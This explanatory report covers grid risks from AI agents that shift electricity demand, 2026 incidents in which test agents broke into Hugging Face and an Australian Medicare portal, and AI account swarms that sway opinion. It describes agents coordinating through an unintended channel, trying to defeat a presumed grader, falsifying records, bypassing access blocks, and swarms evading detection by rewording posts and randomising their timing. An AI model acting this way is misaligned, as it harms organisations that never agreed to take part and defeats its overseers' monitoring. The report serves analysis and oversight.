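ENTSO-E's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), describes how generators disconnected in sequence. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, generators producing another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed one second later by 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss removed some of the equipment holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and protection systems disconnected more generators. One inverter company reported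 that small installations, including household solar panels, had also switched off.

Those three losses add up to about 2 GW, less than the reserve could cover, but the reserve could not counter rising voltage. Automatic equipment cut off customers, as it would after any large loss of generation. Disconnecting them could not stop an overvoltage, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further.

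The cascade that blacked out Portugal began in Spain. The first disconnections in Portugal came only at 12:33:18. A second later the peninsula's grid was losing synchronization with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. A small area of south-western France lost power briefly, but the rest of the continent had no significant disturbance, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026).

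The Iberian blackout had no single critical threshold like Germany's 50.2 hertz. Many Spanish protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs, so settings have to suit the grid as well as vary. The blackout was also hard to reconstruct. Six months later, investigators still lacked some information from Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

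### Agents that chase the same cheap hour

An AI agent could shift car charging, heat pump use or a data centre's computing to the hours when electricity is cheapest. This would save its owner money and often help the grid, since power tends to be cheap when it is plentiful. The danger is that many agents will respond to the same price at once.

A home car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so roughly 430,000 cars that started charging within the same few seconds would add 3 GW of demand and use up the whole reserve. Four 500-megawatt data centres pausing together could remove 2 GW of demand, the largest sudden loss that ENTSO-E treats as a normal incident. Operators can prepare for a jump they expect, but not for one caused by agents that all change their plans in response to the same forecast. Power stations that follow a common timetable already disturb the grid in this way. ENTSO-E lists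 the simultaneous connection and disconnection of many generating units as a cause of frequency rises of up to about 0.15 hertz.

Agents can also create a new peak while trying to avoid the old one. Suppose ordinary demand is 50 GW in one hour and 46 GW in the next, and agents control another 8 GW that can run in either. They all choose the second hour, so demand there rises to 54 GW. The first hour is then cheaper, so the next day they all switch to it, which raises its demand to 58 GW and leaves 46 GW in the second. If they keep following the previous day's prices, they switch hours every day. A coordinator could keep demand at 52 GW in both hours by putting 2 GW in the first and 6 GW in the second.

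The example assumes that every agent reacts to yesterday's prices in the same way. Real agents would differ in their forecasts and their owners' needs, and a good one would learn that many others also shift their demand to the cheap hour. Grid operators have not reported a disturbance caused by AI agents that schedule demand.

### What the simulations have tested

Recent simulations mostly test how well AI can schedule car charging, and the results are somewhat encouraging. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.6 scheduled 24 hours of charging at one site in 15-minute steps. The language model interpreted the request and passed the calculation to a conventional optimisation program. In one example with seven cars, the agent met every request, but this was an easy case because the load peaked at 17.38 kilowatts, far below the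 limit of 50. On congested days, a language model working without the optimisation program broke hard limits, while the agent that used the program did not. This supports leaving physical limits to ordinary software, but it does not show what happens when many such agents respond to one another.

*LLM-Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Unified Electric Vehicles-Charging Station-Grid Optimization* (2026) addresses that second problem with different kinds of agent that learn by trial and error to set prices, transmit power and charge cars with batteries of 72.6 to 125 kilowatt-hours. A language model changes the weight given to each goal when the system becomes unbalanced. However, the method requires training all the agents together, which competing car makers and energy companies may not allow.

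*Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles* (Rate, Le Guern and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to modelling separately owned cars, because each simulated car makes its own charging decisions based on the price, its battery level and its deadline. The study compares two learning methods at different levels of congestion, including in fleets that mix the two, with prices derived from real solar production. All three studies are about car charging, so we cannot use them to estimate how likely agents are to destabilise a continental grid.

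Coordination can work because many cars stay plugged in for longer than they need to charge. A car that is plugged in for 13 hours and needs three hours of charging can wait up to ten hours. *A Multi-Agent, Laxity-Based Aggregation Strategy for Cost-Effective Electric Vehicle Charging* (2025) proposes using this slack, which engineers call laxity, to keep a neighbourhood's transformer from overloading.

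The better evidence that controlled demand can steady a grid comes from outside AI. From 2013, a German scheme paid large industrial users to be ready to cut their consumption. Grid operators had to seek offers for 3 GW of cuts each month, half available within seconds and the rest within 15 minutes. A data centre that can postpone its work could offer the same service. In such a scheme, a single operator decides who stops and when, a form of coordination that agents responding independently to a price would lack.

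### Limits in the device and guidance for operators

A limit on how fast a device can change its power use would work whatever the agent decided. If 430,000 cars started charging at random times over 15 minutes, demand would grow by 0.2 GW a minute instead of jumping by 3 GW. ENTSO-E similarly recommended that small generators reconnecting after a disturbance wait at least a minute for the frequency to settle, then raise their output by no more than 20 per cent of their maximum each minute. Like a trading halt, such a limit gives others time to respond, but it slows each device instead of stopping the whole system. The charger itself would have to enforce the limit, as a bank would enforce a limit on withdrawals by agents.

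On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which offers guidance for infrastructure operators. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a power station's turbines. According to Cyber Compliance Watch, the agencies ask operators to understand the particular risks of AI, consider carefully where they use it, test it continuously and keep it under human oversight. The dangers CISA names include models that no longer match the process they describe and AI that bypasses safety procedures.

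This advice is sensible for a control room, but it is addressed to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which doesn't include a household that lets an agent charge its car. A grid company could follow every principle and still face a sudden surge from chargers it does not own, some of them in other countries. Connection rules like the EU's code for generators could cover those chargers, as long as governments agree on the rules before millions of chargers are in place.

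## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed that, during training and testing, their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The trading programs, cloud software and solar inverters in the earlier cases, by contrast, did what people had programmed them to do. In the largest incident, about 700 agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers in many countries. A few weeks earlier, a single OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far that agents can organise themselves in large numbers without anyone asking them to. The Medicare case did little damage, but it shows how dependent a government can be on a foreign company for basic facts about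 what an agent did.

### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym tests whether an AI model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August 2026 that it runs such tests in a closed environment. It turns off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking so it can measure the most a model can do.

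From 7 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Most of what we know about their behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

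An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. On these tasks, a very persistent agent keeps searching where others would give up and fail, and it eventually tries methods that the rules forbid.

### How 1,200 agents came to exchange messages

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all downloaded software from the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used that service to leave a note asking others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents, a small fraction of those OpenAI had started, had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

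The agents soon divided up the work. One with a large budget took over the first agent's notes and gave assignments to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents adopted terms such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid spoiling one another's experiments, although this did not always prevent conflict. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, even though each agent was scored individually. The test instructions did not call for any of this. One OpenAI researcher said the agents' earlier training in collaboration could explain why they accepted requests from one another, but the investigators had no mandate to look into that.

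Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. A lone agent will make all three about once in a billion attempts. With 1,200 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still only about 1 in 830,000. If they share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once by anyone, which has a probability of

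1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

The chance of getting all three is then about 0.70³, or 34 per cent. Real discoveries are not independent, and agents waste effort duplicating work. Still, a test of one agent, or of many truly isolated agents, could miss a danger of this kind almost entirely.

The agents also spread a mistake through their messages. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking their targets, and could have received full marks by submitting them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that a second program would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, yet hundreds of agents spent several days looking for ways to defeat it. Nearly all of them ran on one model and relied on the same paper, so their behaviour was correlated, and they exchanged tens of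 thousands of messages without correcting the mistake.

### From the message board to Hugging Face

Some of the agents expected to learn how the scoring worked from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data.

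About 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack at that point, and within hours over 90 per cent were. By the afternoon of 11 July the agents could run their own code on the company's servers, and several were assigning the others to different parts of the attack. About 60 per cent of the board's traffic was now about Hugging Face.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets. They also gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, read limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they altered code in one private repository, but the change was never included in a released product. OpenAI also found that the agents had, in a few cases, used accounts or applications at other companies.

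In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it mainly because they expected the shared research to be useful and because they tended to help other agents that asked. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, according to the LessWrong copy of the investigators' report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

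According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Guarding those answers more carefully would have left these agents with much the same reason to attack, whereas removing the impossible tasks might have kept many of them from looking for help.

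### How the attack ended

Much of the attack ended at around 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process stopped them. It cannot have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

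On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. Its staff then found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins during its own investigation. The companies realised on 20 July, only after comparing their records, that they were investigating the same incident.

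OpenAI ended the tests that day and announced the connection on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. Agents in training had left messages for one another as early as 12 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents that were using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Heavy use by agents then took down the software service on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents created a new message board the next day. OpenAI says that these agents ran on a model trained while the earlier board existed, so the model may have kept the habit of looking for messages even after they were deleted.

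Agents could also benefit from other agents' work without exchanging messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model came across material left behind by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's network.

### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, including some 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI did not pay them. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six similar to ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post and one added at OpenAI's request. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed in it any removal that was important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report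 on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at that one week. Their remit excluded the training that produced this behaviour and OpenAI's handling of the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that companies should give investigators the access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

A more unusual weakness is that the investigators, who had far too much material to read themselves, gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The original agents had also falsified entries in at least 7 per cent of the records, though all the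 examples the investigators found were small experiments. The broad sequence of events is better supported than any single explanation of why an agent acted as it did, because much of that sequence also appears in OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's own findings.

### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI had given the agent that broke into the Australian portal a research question, not a hacking test. The question was about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, the kind a user might ask. The agent ran on an experimental model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal blocked the agent from some information, and the agent then found a way around the block.

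In November, an Australian minister released documents that detail the sequence of events. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports their contents in Australian time, so the 18 June access appears there as early on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident after reviewing earlier training and testing |
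| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
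| 24 September | Prime minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of a rapid review |

The portal stayed online with the weakness for 88 days after the agent exploited it. OpenAI did not notice for up to 54 of those days, then knew for at least 29 more without telling Australia. The agency took the last five days to find the email and check the claim. A duty to report incidents promptly after discovering them would have shortened only the second period, and better monitoring would have reduced the total delay more.

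KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it told the New South Wales government about a further hack within 48 hours.

At the hearing, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand the facts first. He accepted that it should have told Australia sooner, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Reporting every suspicion can be counterproductive, since an agency that receives hundreds of vague warnings may overlook the serious one. But Services Australia could have closed the portal after a two-line message, and the agency bore the risk while OpenAI waited.

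### What Australia could and could not do

Once Australia knew of the break-in, it could protect its own system. Services Australia took the portal offline, searched its logs and began to repair the weakness, and the minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. Officials arranged a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. Parliament questioned OpenAI in public, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend and sent Kwon.

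Kwon agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The agency's logs could show what had reached its servers, but the agent's instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

Because of this dependence, Australia's first public account could only be as accurate as OpenAI's findings at the time. OpenAI's email of 10 September said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this. Later that month, OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had also described the agents' activity on three other government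 websites as "entirely normal". But according to OpenAI's statement, agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried without success to bypass access controls at a national health statistics agency. These details are consistent with OpenAI's finding that no individual medical records were accessed.

The Australian government only partly controlled the timing of the announcement. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff read in the news that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days, and asked whether Medicare was among them. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without Australia's agreement.

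Australian law gave the authorities little more power to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government plans legislation in 2027 that would create a regulator and require companies to report incidents. Such a law could punish a company for reporting late, but it would not by itself let Australian officials stop a model running on a computer in the United States.

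Australia caused some of the delay. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the first checks didn't start until after a weekend. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the incident for nine days. The AI Safety Institute seems to have been an afterthought, since a ministerial adviser suggested contacting it partly because people would ask when it had been told. Even a foreign company that reports an incident promptly needs a contact address monitored by someone who knows whom to call.

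### Other incidents and a British test

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests that unintentionally gave them internet access, according to Sibenco. In October, Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites.

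The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, counted 19 unsanctioned internet actions in a test of 122 runs in July 2026. The actions occurred in 10 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of about 4.5 to 14.5 per cent. The rate is specific to the tasks and permissions in that test, so it is not a valid estimate for agents working in a bank or a hospital. But even a far lower rate would produce many incidents at a company that starts tens of thousands of agents in a week.

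The Medicare break-in was the work of one agent that went too far in trying to get an answer, and Anthropic's disclosure concerns a mistake in how people set up the tests. Neither should be counted with the Hugging Face attack as an example of agents acting together. A single agent that goes too far calls for tighter permissions and better monitoring. When agents cooperate, someone also needs to watch the channels between them, including services that were not designed for communication.

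The two kinds of incident may differ in how easily a victim can detect them. Hugging Face noticed within days that hundreds of agents were moving through its systems, while a lone agent that spent about an hour in a little-used statistics portal was not noticed that quickly.

We also know mostly about incidents at companies that have looked for them. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and is spending over $500,000 a day on computing to review about 50 petabytes of old records. A company that did not search would have nothing to report, so the number of disclosures is a poor guide to which company's agents behave best.

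### Were these only tests?

One objection is that all of these incidents happened in training or testing, often with safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". OpenAI argues in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the agents also had impossible tasks, which were likely to bring out bad behaviour.

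The objection is right about public products. These incidents do not show that agents sold to customers are attacking outside systems, and they cannot be used to estimate how often that happens. The objection is less convincing as a reason to disregard the incidents. OpenAI turned off the filters on purpose, but it meant to keep the test isolated, and the isolation failed. Hugging Face and Services Australia were not part of any test. AI companies have to examine new models before releasing them, so they will always have agents in-house that are more capable or less restrained than the ones they sell. When such a test goes wrong, some of the harm falls on organisations that never agreed to take part, which makes it an externality.

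None of the incidents caused system-wide damage. Australian ministers described the Medicare break-in as minor, and the agents at Hugging Face took limited data from one company. They came closest to causing wider damage when they altered the private code, because many developers depend on Hugging Face and a harmful change in a released product could have reached them. That did not happen, and there is no evidence that the agents intended it. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack "a major warning shot". That seems fair given how the agents coordinated, though the damage alone would not justify it.

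Every agent in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so the incident also provides little direct evidence about agents with different owners. Agents from rival companies might be less inclined to help one another, particularly if they run on different models. They would also be harder to stop. OpenAI could end every test and shut down the model once it understood what was happening, but it needed four days after Hugging Face's public notice to work out that its own agents were involved. If the agents had belonged to several companies in different countries, each company would have had to discover its own involvement separately, and could then have switched off only its own agents.

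## Networks of AI accounts that try to sway opinion

The agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work of breaking into computers. Agents could also share the work of influencing people, for example by running thousands of social media accounts that pose as citizens of another country. Governments and private firms have used fake accounts for years, and some now use AI to write the posts. Experiments show that AI can change people's minds in conversation, and that simulated agents with a common goal promote one another's posts. Neither result shows that a network of AI accounts can change how a country votes.

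### How a swarm would work

In an article in the journal *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adjust to people's responses, need little supervision and can work on several platforms. An operation might proceed like this:

1. The operator sets a goal, such as weakening support for a treaty. In an older network, staff would also have to write the posts and schedule them by hand.
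2. Agents map who follows whom and choose communities to join.
3. Each agent adopts a persona and takes part in everyday conversation, perhaps for months.
4. Some personas raise the treaty, while others agree or like the posts. Each one makes the point in language that suits its community, whereas older networks mostly pasted the same text everywhere.
5. The agents track which versions attract replies and shares, then pass the successful ones to the rest of the group.

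A network of AI accounts promoting the same view would look like many people reaching it independently. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people rely more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence. Suppose a reader gives a claim even odds and thinks a stranger is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true than if it is false. One endorsement raises the reader's probability to 60 per cent. Five independent endorsements raise the odds to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. If one operator wrote all five, they should count for no more than one, but a reader who cannot tell will still end up at 88 per cent.

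A swarm could also flood a journalist with abuse that seems to come from unconnected people. Exposing the swarm might still help its operator, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may start to dismiss real ones. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding posts that provoke a reaction, whoever wrote them.

### Why detection by repetition may fail

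Platforms often find fake networks by looking for accounts whose behavior is too similar to be chance. If two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day at random, they will post in the same minute about 10 × 10/1,440 = 0.07 times a day, or once a fortnight. Two accounts that do so eight times a day are almost certainly not posting independently. An agent can avoid this check by waiting a random number of hours before it posts, and a check for copied text by rewording the message.

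Rewording posts may not be enough for a network of AI accounts to avoid detection. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) notes that investigators detect coordinated campaigns through what accounts do together, not through the content of their posts. A swarm can vary its wording and timing, but its accounts still have to support the same cause. Members of a real political movement do that too, which makes it hard for a detector to tell the two apart.

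### Simulated campaigns

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a small imitation of the social network X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 American election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed it. In each of 50 rounds, the agents saw recommended posts and could write, comment, share or follow.

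The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each. In the first, campaigners knew only their goal, and in the second they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed tactics, which a separate agent combined into a strategy.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
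| Similarity of campaigners' posts (1 = identical) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of ordinary users' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Re-shares by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

If the campaigners had re-shared at random and everyone had posted equally often, only 18 per cent of their re-shares (9 in 49) would have gone to teammates. A common goal was therefore enough to produce most of this coordination, and joint planning added little. If real networks behave the same way, investigators who look for a command centre or a private planning channel may not find one.

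According to the paper, the agents received no guidelines on how to coordinate, but its appendix describes the prompt that named their teammates as containing "explicit instructions for coordination". The second version may therefore have tested the effect of those instructions as well as the effect of knowing teammates' names. The agents playing ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaigners, so their re-shares are weak evidence of how people would react.

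These campaigners would have been easy to detect because their posts were far more alike than those of ordinary users. But nobody had told them to disguise themselves, and an operator who feared detection would tell them to.

A later experiment casts some doubt on the influence of apparent agreement. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), agents with assigned personas wrote short posts, voted on them and saw the effects of the votes in later rounds. The agents' wording converged, but spreading a message across several sources gave no reliable advantage when exposure was equal. The paper's conclusions are limited to AI agents, and people may respond differently to a crowd. Researchers can use *IO Factory* (2026) to explore such differences by varying what simulated users see and where it seems to come from.

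### How well AI persuades people

The best evidence on human audiences comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

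Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a chat about something non-political did, professional canvassers 6.9 points, elite debaters 8.3 and AI models about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed but did not close the gap.

AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

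An account in a swarm that posts short comments at a believable pace, to avoid looking automated, loses the advantage that the experiment measured. It may still be as persuasive as a skilled human. An operator can run thousands of such accounts at once, which lowers costs and extends reach but does not make each message more persuasive.

### From one conversation to an electorate

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI had raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, measured against the non-political chat. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

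If a foreign operation got 1 per cent of a country's voters to have a conversation like those in the study, and each voter kept the full 1.9-point shift, average opinion across the electorate would move by 0.019 points on the 100-point scale. Even immediately after the conversations, it would move by only about 0.13 points. Many people can change their view of a policy without changing parties, so a one-point shift on this scale is not equivalent to a one-percentage-point shift in the vote.

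A small effect could still decide a very close election, particularly if the operation reached undecided voters repeatedly. But the study's participants were paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger online that much attention. Rival campaigns could also use the same models, and their efforts might partly cancel out.

Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A count of posts can therefore be a misleading measure of influence. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some of the limits on cost and speed that this human-run operation faced.

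### Operations that have used AI

In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to manage more than 100 fake political accounts on Facebook and X. Claude wrote text for the accounts and decided when each one should comment on, like or share a real user's post. The operation worked for several clients and addressed audiences in different parts of the world, including Europe and Iran. Anthropic did not establish where the operators were based, but many of the people they addressed must have lived in another country.

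The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of genuine users, but that does not show whether they changed anyone's opinion. None of their posts went viral, but this does not prove that the operators failed, because they seem to have wanted long-term relationships with users more than viral posts. Their method comes closer to a swarm than using a chatbot to write propaganda does, because the model chose the accounts' actions as well as their words. But the network had around 100 accounts, far fewer than the thousands of personas that Schroeder and colleagues have in mind.

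In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced action against 968 accounts on X. It said Russian operators had created the accounts, some of which posed as Americans, with the help of AI. Political campaigns and covert operations have since begun to use AI to converse with members of the public, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### Moltbook, a social network for agents

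Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a discussion forum for AI agents. People could read it but were not supposed to post. Most of its agents used OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its owner's behalf. People soon shared screenshots in which agents apparently noticed that they were being watched and suggested moving to private channels, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, which by then had a claimed total of about 2.8 million agents.

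The security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone. Its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. According to Fortune (2026), a Wiz researcher wrote that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was AI or a person with a script. Owners also write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains, so an agent that posts without prompting may still be expressing views its owner chose.

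Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use the timing of posts to distinguish agents' unprompted activity from activity prompted by humans. OpenClaw agents normally wake at set intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Four gaps of 4 hours give a score of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

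These percentages are rough. A program that posts at random moments would score about 1, so an account that posts irregularly may not have a person behind it. Li found no link between an account's timing and the other signs of human involvement he checked. His main test was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. He writes in one passage that the human-influenced accounts returned first and in another that the autonomous ones did. The data support the conclusion that people directed much of the activity, but they do not establish a precise share.

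Li also found four accounts that had written 32 per cent of the comments he analysed, almost all of them on one day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, so a search for repeated text would probably have missed them, but their timing made them detectable. However, the 32 per cent figure depends heavily on the sample. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 2.2 million comments from roughly the same period for *The Moltbook Files*, and the comments Li attributes to the four accounts would make up only about 6 per cent of that total.

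The agents had little sustained conversation. Brach and colleagues found that most comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that half of all first comments arrived within about 34 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether the agents influenced one another. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they responded strongly to social rewards and adopted the norms of their communities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found little sign that interaction changed them.

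Moltbook cannot show whether AI accounts sway people, because the accounts mostly addressed one another. It is also poor evidence about independent agents, because one person may control several accounts and people may imitate agents, as *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns. Screenshots attributed to the site did affect public opinion by persuading some readers that machines were plotting against them. According to Li, an AI researcher found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

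### Proof of personhood

One response is to require proof that each account belongs to a different person. An issuer would check someone's identity once and give them a digital credential. A platform could then confirm that the credential was valid and not already in use, without learning the person's name. If Moltbook had allowed one agent per person, it would have had about 17,000 agents instead of 1.5 million.

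Requiring verified credentials would make large networks more expensive, but an operator could still pay people to lend their credentials, or hijack verified accounts. The requirement would also exclude some genuine users. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may need anonymity to speak safely. They suggest letting verified users post anonymously, which hides their identities from the public but not necessarily from the issuer of the credentials, which may be the government they are criticising. They also suggest a small subscription fee. At £1 a month, an operator with 10,000 accounts would pay £10,000 a month. A government could easily afford that, but some ordinary users could not afford £1.

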